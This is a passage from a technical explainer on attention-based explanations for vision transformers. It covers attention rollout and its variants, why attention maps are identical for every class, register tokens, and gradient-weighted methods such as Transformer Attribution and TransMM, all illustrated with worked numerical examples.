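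Chefer and colleagues cite earlier work that assumes heads within a layer differ in relevance, which makes a plain average a poor choice. Their own method weights each head's attention using the class score. Ayyar and colleagues propose RFEM, which separates the heads without a class score. They multiply the matrices of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on. In each product they keep only the entries that lie a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean and set them to 1. They then add up the filtered maps, weighting each by the largest entry in its product. This keeps heads with nearly uniform attention from diluting heads with a strong preference.

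On photographs of Mexican buildings, RFEM had a deletion area of 0.323, compared with 0.345 for rollout (lower is better). In the insertion test, which starts without the image content and adds the most important parts first, RFEM scored 0.867 against 0.848 (higher is better). These gains are small relative to the standard deviations, which were about 0.17 for deletion and 0.09 for insertion. RFEM also correlated better with records of where people looked (0.45 against 0.41). RFEM changes both the treatment of heads and the filtering, and these comparisons do not separate their effects.

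RFEM's map also depends on how the heads are numbered, which is arbitrary. Every layer mixes its heads' outputs, so head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next. Renumbering the heads of a single layer, together with their parts of the output matrix, would leave the model's function unchanged but would change the products for each head, and with them the map. Averaging loses the differences between heads, but it does not depend on their numbering.

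### Leaving out the MLP and the normalisation

The reply to this objection is that neither operation moves information between tokens. Biccari and colleagues therefore consider attention a natural place to study how tokens interact, but they stress that rollout does not fully describe how the tokens evolve.

But after the first attention step, each token is a mixture, such as the 90% dog and 10% cat at the dog position in the two-layer example. An MLP could suppress the features that came from the dog and amplify those from the cat. [CLS] would then receive mostly information about the cat when it attends to the dog position, but rollout would still credit 90% of that step to the dog.

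Several researchers have added these parts back into the calculation. Kobayashi and colleagues included layer normalisation in 2021. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the analysis to the MLP, with its own residual connection and normalisation, and finds that these blocks also affect how language models mix context into a token. Its method needs only the forward pass, a practical advantage it shares with rollout.

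TokenTM treats the MLP as an attention step in which every token attends only to itself. It represents this step as the identity matrix plus a diagonal matrix of transformation weights. This can make a token count for more or less in later layers, but it scales everything in the token by the same factor, so it cannot represent an MLP that takes a token containing information about both a dog and a cat and removes only the dog information.

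### Contributions that cancel

All entries in rollout's matrices are zero or positive, so a path can only add to a patch's total. In the model, two vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. Suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.5 to a patch with the value (4, −1) and 0.5 to a patch with the value (−4, 1). The sum is (0, 0), so the two patches together contribute nothing, but rollout would show both as bright. Chefer and colleagues object that tokens can get high scores when their contributions should have cancelled out.

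Measuring lengths does not help, because a length is never negative, and both vectors would score 2.06. Wu and colleagues considered multiplying by the cosine, which is negative for vectors that point in opposite directions. They rejected this because negative entries distort the signs when matrices are multiplied across layers, since two negative factors make a positive one. The exponential in their formula avoids this by making every weight positive, so a token whose direction a layer has reversed still gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the direction factor of one that kept its direction.

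Whether a contribution raises or lowers the score also depends on the class. In the one-layer example, the dog patch raised the "dog" score by 2.0 and lowered the "cat" score by 0.5. Rollout doesn't use class scores, so no choice of positive weights can recover both signs. Here, one can defend only the narrower claim that rollout traces where attention could have carried information from, including information that other contributions later cancelled.

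### How much the repairs gain

Wu and colleagues compared TokenTM with other methods by masking parts of images and measuring the area under the model's accuracy curve. They tested a vision transformer called DeiT on ImageNet, using maps for the predicted class. When the most important parts were masked first, the area was 15.75 for TokenTM and 32.34 for rollout, where lower is better. This gap isn't strong evidence for the transformation weights, because TokenTM also multiplies attention by the gradient of a class probability, and TransMM, which uses such gradients but ignores the value vectors, reached 15.88.

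Wu and colleagues also built their method in steps, which better shows what each part adds. All four versions below use class gradients, and the model is ViT-Base on ImageNet. The third and fourth columns give the areas for masking in the two orders.

| Version | Pixel accuracy of segmentation | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregation across layers | 52.94 | 44.92 | 31.95 |
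| Aggregation across layers | 76.30 | 55.25 | 16.98 |
| Aggregation and lengths | 77.50 | 55.03 | 16.28 |
| Aggregation, lengths and directions | 78.22 | 55.42 | 16.18 |

Combining the layers accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The transformation weights add about two points in segmentation and less than one in either masking order. They correct an error in the derivation of rollout, but the error seems to have little effect on this test once the maps use class gradients. The experiment does not show how much the weights would improve rollout without gradients.

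The most-important-first area fell from 22.57 with only the first three layers to 20.17 with six, 19.24 with nine and 16.18 with all twelve. These results support rollout's multiplication across layers more clearly than its other parts, although the matrices multiplied here already contain class information.

### When all rows become alike

A different problem arises even if one accepts all the simplifications. The heat map tells us something about [CLS] in particular only if the [CLS] row of the rollout matrix R differs from the other rows. The Dobrushin coefficient κ, which measures how far apart the rows are, was 0.56 for the two-layer example. Biccari and colleagues show what follows when κ is small. If v is the average of all rows and d the number of tokens, then

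κ(R) ≤ max_i Σ_j |R_ij − v_j| ≤ (2(d − 1)/d) κ(R)

The middle term is the distance between v and the row that differs from it most. When κ is close to 0, every row is close to v, so R is close to a rank-one matrix whose rows all equal v. In the two-layer example, v is (0.16, 0.43, 0.41). The largest distance is 0.69, between the bounds of 0.56 and 0.75, so the rows are still far apart.

In a model where they are not, the map would show which patches contribute to all tokens, but nothing specific to the token the classifier reads.

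Biccari and colleagues' age-prediction models had 3 to 20 layers and one token for each of 72 metabolic variables. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.012 with 7, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy stayed roughly level. The researchers calculated it for the rollout matrix averaged over all test cases. Averaging can hide differences between rows, so the coefficient for a single person may be higher.

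These models process tables, so the figures do not carry over to vision transformers. The theory alone does not settle the matter either. For rollout, it gives the bound

κ(R) ≤ Π_l (1 + κ(A_l))/2

where the product runs over the layers. A softmax gives only positive weights, so κ(A_l) is below 1 in every layer, but it can be very close to 1. If it is 0.5 in each of 12 layers, the bound is 0.03. If it is 0.9, the bound is 0.54 and says little about whether the rows are alike. High values are plausible in the early layers of a vision transformer if most heads there stay close to the patch being updated, since two distant patches would then take from different parts of the image.

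The speed of the contraction also depends on rollout's equal split between attention and the residual path. In the extreme case of mixing, where all rows of every attention matrix are identical, κ after 12 layers would be 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002 with the equal split and 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07 if the residual path's share were 0.8. Overstating attention's share can therefore make the tokens look more thoroughly mixed than they are.

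Rows can be alike without being uniform. For example, κ = 0 both when every row is uniform and when every row puts its full weight on the same patch. In the age-prediction models, the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between v and a uniform row was about 0.02 before training and between 0.13 and 0.16 after it. The maximum for 72 variables is 1.97, so even the trained profiles were fairly uniform. A heat map of such values could still look sharply patterned because the values are rescaled for display.

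Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout's ranking of the variables with scores from a gradient-based attribution method. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, but the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads information, not as a faithful attribution of the prediction.

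### Rollout as a description of routing

The case for rollout starts from the same narrow reading, that it follows the routes by which patches can reach [CLS] through all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, tests whether such a method is more faithful than one that reconstructs importance from gradients. The researchers trained four kinds of model on images of semiconductor wafers, each with one of nine labels, in which defective chips form patterns such as a ring or a scratch. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer.

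They trained each model three times and tested 594 images per model type. The deletion test set pixels to zero and measured the probability of the predicted class. ViT-Tiny with rollout did best, with an area under the curve of 0.211, compared with 0.432 for Swin, and 0.495 and 0.525 for the convolutional networks. It had the lowest area in eight of the nine classes. It also did best in the insertion test, with 0.693 against 0.480 to 0.534 for the others. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier of the four, but the ranking held on the 140 images that all four models classified correctly.

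Comparisons between different models cannot show how much of the gap is due to rollout. The researchers therefore also tried other explanations on ViT-Tiny itself:

| Method for ranking the pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 |
| [CLS] attention in the last layer | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The figures for RISE and random order come from a single training run, in which rollout scored 0.221. Rollout clearly beat both random order and the last layer's attention, so on these images, multiplying attention across layers captured something the model used. Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the same network.

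RISE was more than twice as good as rollout by this measure. It runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of each image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model still assigns to the class. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but rollout needs only one forward pass. The researchers conclude that an explanation based on a model's own attention is compatible with the model but not necessarily the best one available.

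The result also depends on how pixels are removed. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero removes the evidence of a defect there. Blurring the pixels instead raised rollout's area for ViT-Tiny to 0.693. One of the convolutional networks now had the best score, 0.559, and only Swin, at 0.700, was worse than ViT-Tiny. The researchers suggest that blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the model to recognise.

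On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, the researchers used models pre-trained on ImageNet to tell good items from defective ones. Rollout was the worst of the four model-specific explanations at finding the pixels behind the model's decision, with a deletion area of 0.770 compared with 0.413 for the best, though it beat the last layer's attention, which scored 0.857. Yet its maps overlapped most with the true defects, with an intersection over union of 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. This part of the study used one training run, and ViT-Tiny was again the least accurate model, so the results do not isolate the cause.

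Even rollout's advantage over raw attention does not hold on every dataset. In tests by Wu and colleagues, rollout did better than raw attention on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. On ImageNet it did worse in both masking orders, with a most-important-first area of 32.34 against 25.44 (lower is better). The wafer images also favour rollout because each has a single label and the test covers only the predicted class, so a map that follows the routes of attention can do well without separating the evidence for different classes.

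## Why attention maps and rollout look the same for every class

Neither rollout nor raw attention can separate the evidence for two classes in any image, because the class is not an input to either calculation. This is easy to overlook when a map is sharp, even though some of the sharpest attention maps come from models trained without labels.

### Sharp maps without labels

The best-known example is DINO, a training method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one photograph. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones. Each network turns its final [CLS] vector into a probability distribution P over 65,536 outputs that have no names. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

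−Σ P_teacher log P_student

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The student sees a small crop, such as a dog's ear, and learns to predict the teacher's output for most of the picture. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same distribution for every image.

When Caron and colleagues plotted the attention of [CLS] in the last layer, it outlined the objects in the photographs. To measure this, they kept the patches that held 60% of the attention (their appendix gives 80% for the same results) and compared the shape with human outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. The score is intersection over union, in percent, for a small vision transformer with 16 × 16 patches:

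| Training | Overlap with the outlines |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| With labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1 |
| MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 46.3 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 46.8 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 47.8 |

The model trained with labels scored only 5.3 points above random weights. Three other self-supervised methods did slightly better than DINO, so the outlines are not unique to DINO, and the small crops do not explain them either. The published pictures make both kinds of model look better because they show the best head of each. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and its successors, still uses the comparison of 45.9 with 27.3, but these are results for small models from 2021.

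DINO has had two successors, DINOv2 in 2023 and DINOv3 in 2025. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINOv3's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.689 billion images and distilled it into smaller ones. Larger models did not always produce cleaner attention maps, and DINOv2's were worse than DINO's in one respect, described below.

### The class is not an input

Let θ stand for all the weights of the backbone and x for the image. The attention matrix of layer l is then a function A_l(x; θ), and the score of class c is

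f_c(x) = w_c · z(x; θ) + b_c

where z is the final [CLS] vector, and w_c and b_c are the classifier's weights and bias for that class. Raw attention and rollout both come from these matrices alone, without w_c or b_c, so asking about a different class changes nothing in the calculation. One could even replace the whole classifier and get the same map.

In the one-layer example, [CLS] gave the dog patch a weight of 0.5 and the cat patch 0.3, and z was (1.7, 0.4). The backbone stays fixed while four different classifiers read this vector:

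| Question | w_c | Score | From dog patch | From cat patch | Raw attention (dog, cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog? | (1, 0) | 1.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Cat? | (0, 1) | 0.4 | −0.5 | +0.9 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Pet of either kind? | (1, 1) | 2.1 | +1.5 | +0.6 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Cat rather than dog? | (−1, 1) | −1.3 | −2.5 | +1.2 | 0.5, 0.3 |

The contributions change size and sign from row to row, but the map stays the same. It happens to rank the patches correctly for "dog" and "pet", but in reverse order for the other two questions.

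The argument applies to every variant of rollout that uses only attention weights, including attention flow, taking the maximum or minimum over heads, discarding weak weights, and multiplying each head separately. It also applies to attention weighted by the length of the value vectors, because the value and output matrices belong to the backbone. TokenTM produces different maps for different classes only because it adds a class gradient. Gradient methods use the fact that the class score depends on the attention weights, even though the weights don't depend on the class.

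For a given image, attention maps and rollout produce the same map for every class. Brocki and colleagues measured a class sensitivity of zero for attention maps on photographs with several objects. The maps can seem to follow the class because they highlight the dog in one photograph and the cat in another, but in that comparison the image has changed as well as the class.

### Three readings of a sharp map

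People may conclude from a map like DINO's that it follows the objects, reflects the labels the model learned, or explains why the model chose a class. These conclusions need separate evidence.

Whether attention follows objects depends on the model. The overlap scores show that it often does in self-supervised models, but it barely did in the supervised model from the same comparison.

Attention maps can reflect class labels only if the backbone was trained with them. Brocki and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a frozen DINO backbone, which had been trained without labels. The model classified ImageNet photographs with 77.0% accuracy, but its attention maps were the same as before the classifier was added, so the labels could not have influenced them.

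The [CLS] vectors of many images can be used to tell classes apart, but the attention map of a single image does not contain one picture per class. When Caron and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing the photographs' [CLS] vectors with those of labelled images, the small DINO model reached 74.5% accuracy. The caption of their first figure is easy to misread on this point, because it describes the maps as showing that the model learns "class-specific features".

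Attention alone cannot explain why the model predicted "dog" rather than "cat", because the map is identical for both classes and so cannot distinguish what raises one score from what raises the other. A map that covers only the dog may still be a good guess at the evidence for "dog", but that guess relies on the viewer's assumption that the model recognises dogs from the part of the image that shows them.

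### Picking a head for a class

Caron and colleagues show examples in which separate heads of a layer attend to different objects or parts, even small or partly hidden ones. This suggests a way to get class-specific maps from attention, by using the map of the head that attends to the cat as the map for "cat".

In an ordinary vision transformer, nothing ties a head to a class. *Know Your Attention Maps* (Hanna and Borth, 2025) names this as a main obstacle to using attention for segmentation. In the earlier two-head example, the first head gave the dog and cat patches weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and the second gave them 0.3 and 0.5. If both heads use the value vectors (4, −1) and (−1, 3) for these patches, the second head produces (0.7, 1.2), so it raises the "dog" score even though it attends mostly to the cat. A viewer who calls it the cat head has assigned the class by eye, based on where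 the head attends. One could instead choose the head with the largest effect on the "cat" score, but then the class score would be part of the method.

Hanna and Borth's solution is an exception. They give the model one [CLS] token per class and train it with image-level labels. At each training step, they zero the outputs of half the tokens whose classes are absent from the image, which encourages each token to specialise in its own class. Without this masking, the maps often showed the right shapes but for the wrong class. On the PASCAL VOC validation images, segmentation masks made from the finished maps had an average intersection over union of 73.7% with the human outlines.

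With a separate [CLS] token for each class, the attention matrix has one row for "dog" and another for "cat", so you choose a class by choosing its row. This requires a new architecture and training with labels, and the method cannot produce class maps for an existing model with only one [CLS] token. The attention weights are also still positive, so the "cat" row cannot show that the dog is evidence against "cat".

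### Fine-tuning and the lung scans

Fine-tuning the backbone changes θ and therefore the attention matrices. Suppose the two-patch model learns to tell dog breeds apart, and [CLS] raises its weight on the dog patch from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers its weight on the cat patch from 0.3 to 0.1. The new map reflects the task, because the cat patch is of little use for recognising a breed. But the map is the same for "boxer" and "poodle", because training fits a single θ to all the classes and each image still gets one map.

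Comparing the maps before and after fine-tuning can therefore show how the task as a whole changed them, but not which part of the change is due to each class.

The limit is clearest when the evidence for two classes lies in the same place. Brocki and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO backbone to classify nodules in lung scans as benign or malignant. The attention stayed on the nodule almost every time, for both labels. The map is probably useful for checking that the model does not rely on the edge of the scan, but it does not show a doctor which parts of the nodule suggested cancer, since both diagnoses depend on the same patches.

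### Bright spots in the background

Attention maps can also mislead about location. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that DINOv2 worked badly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a model's patch features without labels. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots in the background. The maps of DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, had them too, but those of the original DINO did not.

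The spots belong to tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others at the model's output. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens were above the cutoff. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. They tend to come from patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

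Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training linear classifiers on one token at a time. A classifier could recover the patch's position in the image from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. However, classifiers identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with only 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary token, compared with 79.1% from an outlier and 87.3% from [CLS]. The researchers infer that large models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and reuse the tokens to store information about the whole image.

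A bright spot on the sky therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the sky matters, because the token there may carry information about the dog. Rollout can correct for some of this, because it tracks what the sky token received from other patches. But it weights attention and the residual path equally, so in every layer it treats at least half of each token as carried over from the previous layer. If one layer largely overwrites the sky token, rollout will still credit too much to the sky.

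In OpenCLIP, however, the artifacts appear in the keys and queries but not in the values, so a bright spot may mark a token that passes on little of its unusual content. Darcet and colleagues leave open why the values lack the artifacts.

### Registers

Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens to the input, called registers, where the model can store global information. Like [CLS], each register starts from a learned vector and belongs to no patch, but the model discards it at the end. Retraining with registers removed the outliers among the patch tokens in all three kinds of model. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four in most experiments, which added less than 2% to the computation.

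The unusual tokens had moved to the registers. In a model with one register, aircraft could be classified from that register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from the outliers in the same model without registers. Classification on ImageNet stayed about the same or improved slightly. With DINOv2, registers raised the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST located objects correctly from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below the 61.9% reported for the original DINO. With OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

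Registers can remove the bright spots from a raw attention map, but the cleaner map can hide a route that those spots made visible. Suppose [CLS] puts 0.2 of its attention on itself, 0.4 on a register, 0.3 on the dog patch and 0.1 on the cat patch. The raw map leaves out the register and shows the dog three times as bright as the cat. But if the register took 90% of its content from the cat patch and 10% from the dog patch, the totals are 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 for the cat and 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34 for the dog. Rollout includes such paths if the calculation keeps the registers' rows and columns until the last step.

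Some registers also attend to different objects in the scene, although training did not require this. Like heads, registers are not assigned to classes.

Later work has questioned whether retraining is necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and edits their activations to imitate registers in a model that is already trained. It also relates the outliers to "attention sinks", tokens that attract excessive attention in language models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and defines outliers as the 2% of each model's tokens with the largest norms. Every model has outliers by this definition, including the original DINO, so it is useful for studying how these tokens behave but can't determine whether a model has artifacts.

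### Training for cleaner maps

DINOv3 keeps the registers and adds Gram anchoring to address a separate problem, which Siméoni and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3*: patch features degrade during long training. Gram anchoring uses the table of dot products between all pairs of patch features in an image. Training pushes the student's table towards that of an earlier teacher, whose patch features were better (*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"*, 2025). The features can change as long as their dot products stay similar.

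This acts on the features and only indirectly on the attention weights, and its benefits vary. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), anchoring to a DINO model substantially improved patch matching between views of an image in a Base-sized model. In a Large model, it did not improve matching consistently, but it made patch appearance easier to recover from deep layers.

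Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, found that the attention heads of DINOv2 often attend to much the same thing. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, every head attended at least partly to the box. They therefore add two terms to the training loss, both based on a random rectangle in each image. For the first, the student receives the whole image but keeps only the five heads that attend most to the inside of the rectangle, and its output must match the teacher's output for that crop alone. For the second, the student keeps the heads that attend most to the outside, and its output must match the teacher's output for the image with the rectangle masked.

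They then averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over heads, split each map at its mean, and compared the result with human outlines. The figures are average intersection over union, in percent, for Large models trained from scratch on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 51.94 | 49.66 |
| DINOv2 with focusing losses | 65.77 | 59.57 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 63.67 | 58.10 |
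| DINOv2 with registers and focusing losses | 67.29 | 60.68 |

Registers and the focusing losses each help a lot on their own, but the losses add less once the model has registers. Registers helped much less in published DINOv2 models trained on more data, where they raised the overlap on ImageNet-Segmentation from 52.35 to 53.71, while the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.14% to 73.95%.

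The focusing losses nearly doubled the training time of the model with registers and lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on its features from 82.6% to 81.8%. Each head's attention became more concentrated, and different heads came to attend mostly to different areas of the image. But Nozawa and colleagues cannot choose in advance which head will cover which area. Because the heads specialise by position, a head that usually attends to the left can cover a dog in one photograph and a cat in the next.

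All these methods change the backbone, so the argument about the missing class also applies to the new maps. The segmentation test could not have revealed the problem, because Nozawa and colleagues counted all annotated objects in a PASCAL VOC photograph as a single foreground, even when the objects belonged to different classes. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a map covering both gets a perfect score.

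## Weighting attention by class gradients: Transformer Attribution and TransMM

One backward pass through a vision transformer computes how fast a chosen class score would change as each attention weight in each head increased. Chefer and colleagues used these gradients to make rollout class-specific, first in Transformer Attribution (December 2020) and then in a simpler method, TransMM (March 2021). Both methods multiply across layers, as rollout does, but first weight each attention link by its effect on the class score.

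### The gradient of an attention weight

Write y_c for the score of class c, and ∂y_c/∂A_ij for its gradient with respect to the weight that token i gives to token j. In the one-layer example, the "dog" score was 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.7. Its gradient is therefore 4 for the weight on the dog patch and −1 for the weight on the cat patch. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives:

| [CLS] takes from | Weight | "Dog" gradient | Product | "Cat" gradient | Product |
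|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.5 | 4 | +2.0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Cat patch | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 3 | +0.9 |

The products equal the contributions to the two scores, which the raw attention map could not show. Unlike the attention weights, the gradient reflects the content of the value vectors and how the classifier uses them. In a deeper model, it also passes through all later layers. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* gives as a reason for using gradients that they cover the non-linear steps and the classifier, which rollout leaves out.

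Multiplying by A matters as much as the gradient, because a link with a large gradient but a weight near zero passes little information, even though strengthening it would raise the class score. A link with a large weight but no gradient passes information that doesn't affect the score. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), which adapts the idea to models that answer questions about images, describes the links that remain after the multiplication as both used and useful for the prediction.

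The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to each weight while the others stay fixed. In the model, softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so one weight cannot change alone. If the weight on the dog patch rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other two shrink in proportion, the "cat" score falls by 0.28, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.1.

### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

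Transformer Attribution multiplies the gradient by relevance instead of by attention. Relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. For a linear layer with inputs x_j and weights w_ji, the rule is

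R_j = Σ_i (x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki) R_i

The fractions for each output i add up to 1, so the total relevance of the inputs equals that of the outputs, which is the conservation rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that the rule holds except for a share absorbed by bias terms and by small constants that stabilise the division. Conservation is attractive, according to *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), because each input gets a share of the score and the shares add up to the whole.

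Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. Suppose the attention weights of the one-layer example are the fixed weights of a linear layer. The "dog" score of 1.7 is the sum of 2.0 from the dog patch and −0.3 from the cat patch, so the dog patch gets a relevance of 2.0/1.7 = 1.18 and the cat patch −0.18. The "cat" score of 0.4 is the sum of −0.5 from the dog patch and 0.9 from the cat patch, which gives relevances of −1.25 and 2.25. Both pairs add up to 1, but the second has larger values because its contributions largely cancel.

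The original form of LRP avoids such cancellation by assuming that activations are never negative, but transformers use activation functions that can output negative numbers. For linear layers, Chefer and colleagues therefore keep only the terms where x_j w_ji is zero or positive. In the example, the dog patch would then receive all the relevance for "dog" and the cat patch all the relevance for "cat".

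### Matrix products and skip connections

Linear layers combine the tokens with fixed, learned weights. A transformer also has operations in which both operands depend on the image, so both should receive relevance. These are the matrix products inside attention, such as AV, and the residual (skip) connections, which add two sets of tokens.

The proportional rule counts relevance twice when applied to a matrix product. For example, the dog patch's contribution of 2.0 is the product of the weight 0.5 and the value 4, and the rule assigns the full 2.0 to each of them. Chefer and colleagues prove that the total relevance doubles in any such product.

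A skip connection preserves the total relevance, but the individual values can become very large. If one branch contributes 20 and the other −19, their sum is 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 20 and −19. Errors of this size would dominate the map after a few layers.

Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one normalisation. Let S be the total relevance arriving from above, and let S_u and S_v be the totals that the rule gives to the two operands u and v. They rescale the relevance of u to

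R̄_u = R_u × |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) × S / S_u

and treat v in the same way. The two new totals add up to S, and neither can be negative or exceed S. In a matrix product, S_u and S_v both equal S, so each operand keeps half of its relevance. In the skip connection, the branches end up with 20/39 = 0.51 and 19/39 = 0.49.

In the second case, the branch that contributed −19 lowered the result, but its total relevance is positive after normalisation because dividing by a negative S_v reverses the sign of every entry in that branch. The normalisation therefore limits the overall total but loses the direction of some contributions.

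### Transformer Attribution

For each layer, the method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

M_l = I + mean over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺

Here ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, ∇A_l holds the gradients of y_c, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. As in rollout, the final matrix is the product M_L … M_2 M_1, and its [CLS] row gives the heat map.

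The maps differ between classes mainly because of the gradient. Relevance also starts from the chosen class, but Chefer and colleagues found that LRP maps were nearly the same whichever class they started from. In the deletion test, plain LRP scored almost the same for the predicted class and the correct class (41.94 and 41.93 with the most important pixels masked first, 43.49 for both in the reverse order).

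Relevance can be negative, so the clipping step keeps a link whose gradient and relevance are both negative, because their product is positive. The final map also no longer obeys the conservation rule. Relevance adds up to 1 in every layer, but multiplying it by gradients and discarding the negative products changes the total. A patch's brightness can therefore be used to rank it against other patches, but not to measure its share of y_c.

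### TransMM

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weights themselves:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

In these formulas, R now means the map accumulated so far, rather than LRP relevance. It starts as the identity matrix, because each token contains only itself before the first layer, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. Expanding the updates gives R = (I + Ā_L) … (I + Ā_1), which has the same structure as before. Attention weights are never negative, so clipping now keeps a link only if its gradient is positive.

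The change makes the method much easier to use, because LRP requires a custom version of every type of layer in the network. TransMM needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, which a programmer can record with a few additions to the attention code. For models that combine text with images or an encoder with a decoder, TransMM adds rules for cross-attention and keeps a separate map for each pair of token sets.

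Ali and colleagues call the method GAE, after the title of its paper, while *DEX-AR* (2026), a study of models that generate text about images, calls it CheferCAM. The formula in *DEX-AR* also clips negative values after adding up the heads, not before, so two implementations under the same name can produce different maps. If a link has products of 1.4 in one head and −0.6 in another, clipping first gives an average of 0.7, while clipping last gives 0.4 because the negative head partly offsets the positive one.

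### Two maps for the dog and the cat

The two-layer example can now continue with class gradients. In layer 2, head a has the [CLS] row (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and head b has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with the entries in the order [CLS], dog position, cat position. Suppose the backward passes give these gradients:

| | "Dog" gradient | Product with A | "Cat" gradient | Product with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head a | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 1.4, −0.1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −0.7, 0.1) |
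| Head b | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0.3, −0.5) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, −0.3, 1.0) |
| Mean after clipping | | (0, 0.85, 0) | | (0, 0, 0.55) |

The other two rows of Ā₂ are zero. The classifier uses only the final [CLS] token, so how the patch tokens attend to each other in the last layer cannot affect any score.

In layer 1, the attention weights were (0, 0.8, 0.2) for the dog position and (0, 0.2, 0.8) for the cat position. Suppose the "dog" gradient is 0.5 for the two links from patches into the dog position, and the "cat" gradient is 0.5 for the two links from patches into the cat position. If each class has no positive gradient on any other link in the layer, the only nonzero row of Ā₁ is the dog row, (0, 0.4, 0.1), for the class "dog" and the cat row, (0, 0.1, 0.4), for the class "cat".

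For "dog", the [CLS] row of I + Ā₂ is (1, 0.85, 0), and the dog row of I + Ā₁ is (0, 1.4, 0.1). Multiplying the matrices gives 0.85 × 1.4 = 1.19 for the dog patch and 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 for the cat patch. The same steps for "cat" give 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 for the dog patch and 0.55 × 1.4 = 0.77 for the cat patch.

| Method | Class | [CLS] | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Any | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
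| TransMM | "Dog" | 1 | 1.19 | 0.085 |
| TransMM | "Cat" | 1 | 0.055 | 0.77 |

Rollout gives a single map in which the patches differ little. TransMM gives one map per class, and in each map the class's own patch is 14 times as bright as the other patch. The other patch keeps a small value because layer 1 mixes information between the patches. When [CLS] draws on the dog position to support "dog", it also receives the cat-patch information that was mixed into that position.

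### What clipping leaves out

The cat patch lowers the "dog" score through both heads, but the clipped map still shows it as slightly positive. Without clipping, the layer-2 averages would be (0, 0.85, −0.3) for "dog" and (0, −0.5, 0.55) for "cat". With layer 1 unchanged, the final values for the dog and cat patches would be 1.19 and −0.215 for "dog", and −0.445 and 0.77 for "cat". The signed map for "cat" shows that the dog is evidence against a cat, while the clipped map makes the dog look unimportant.

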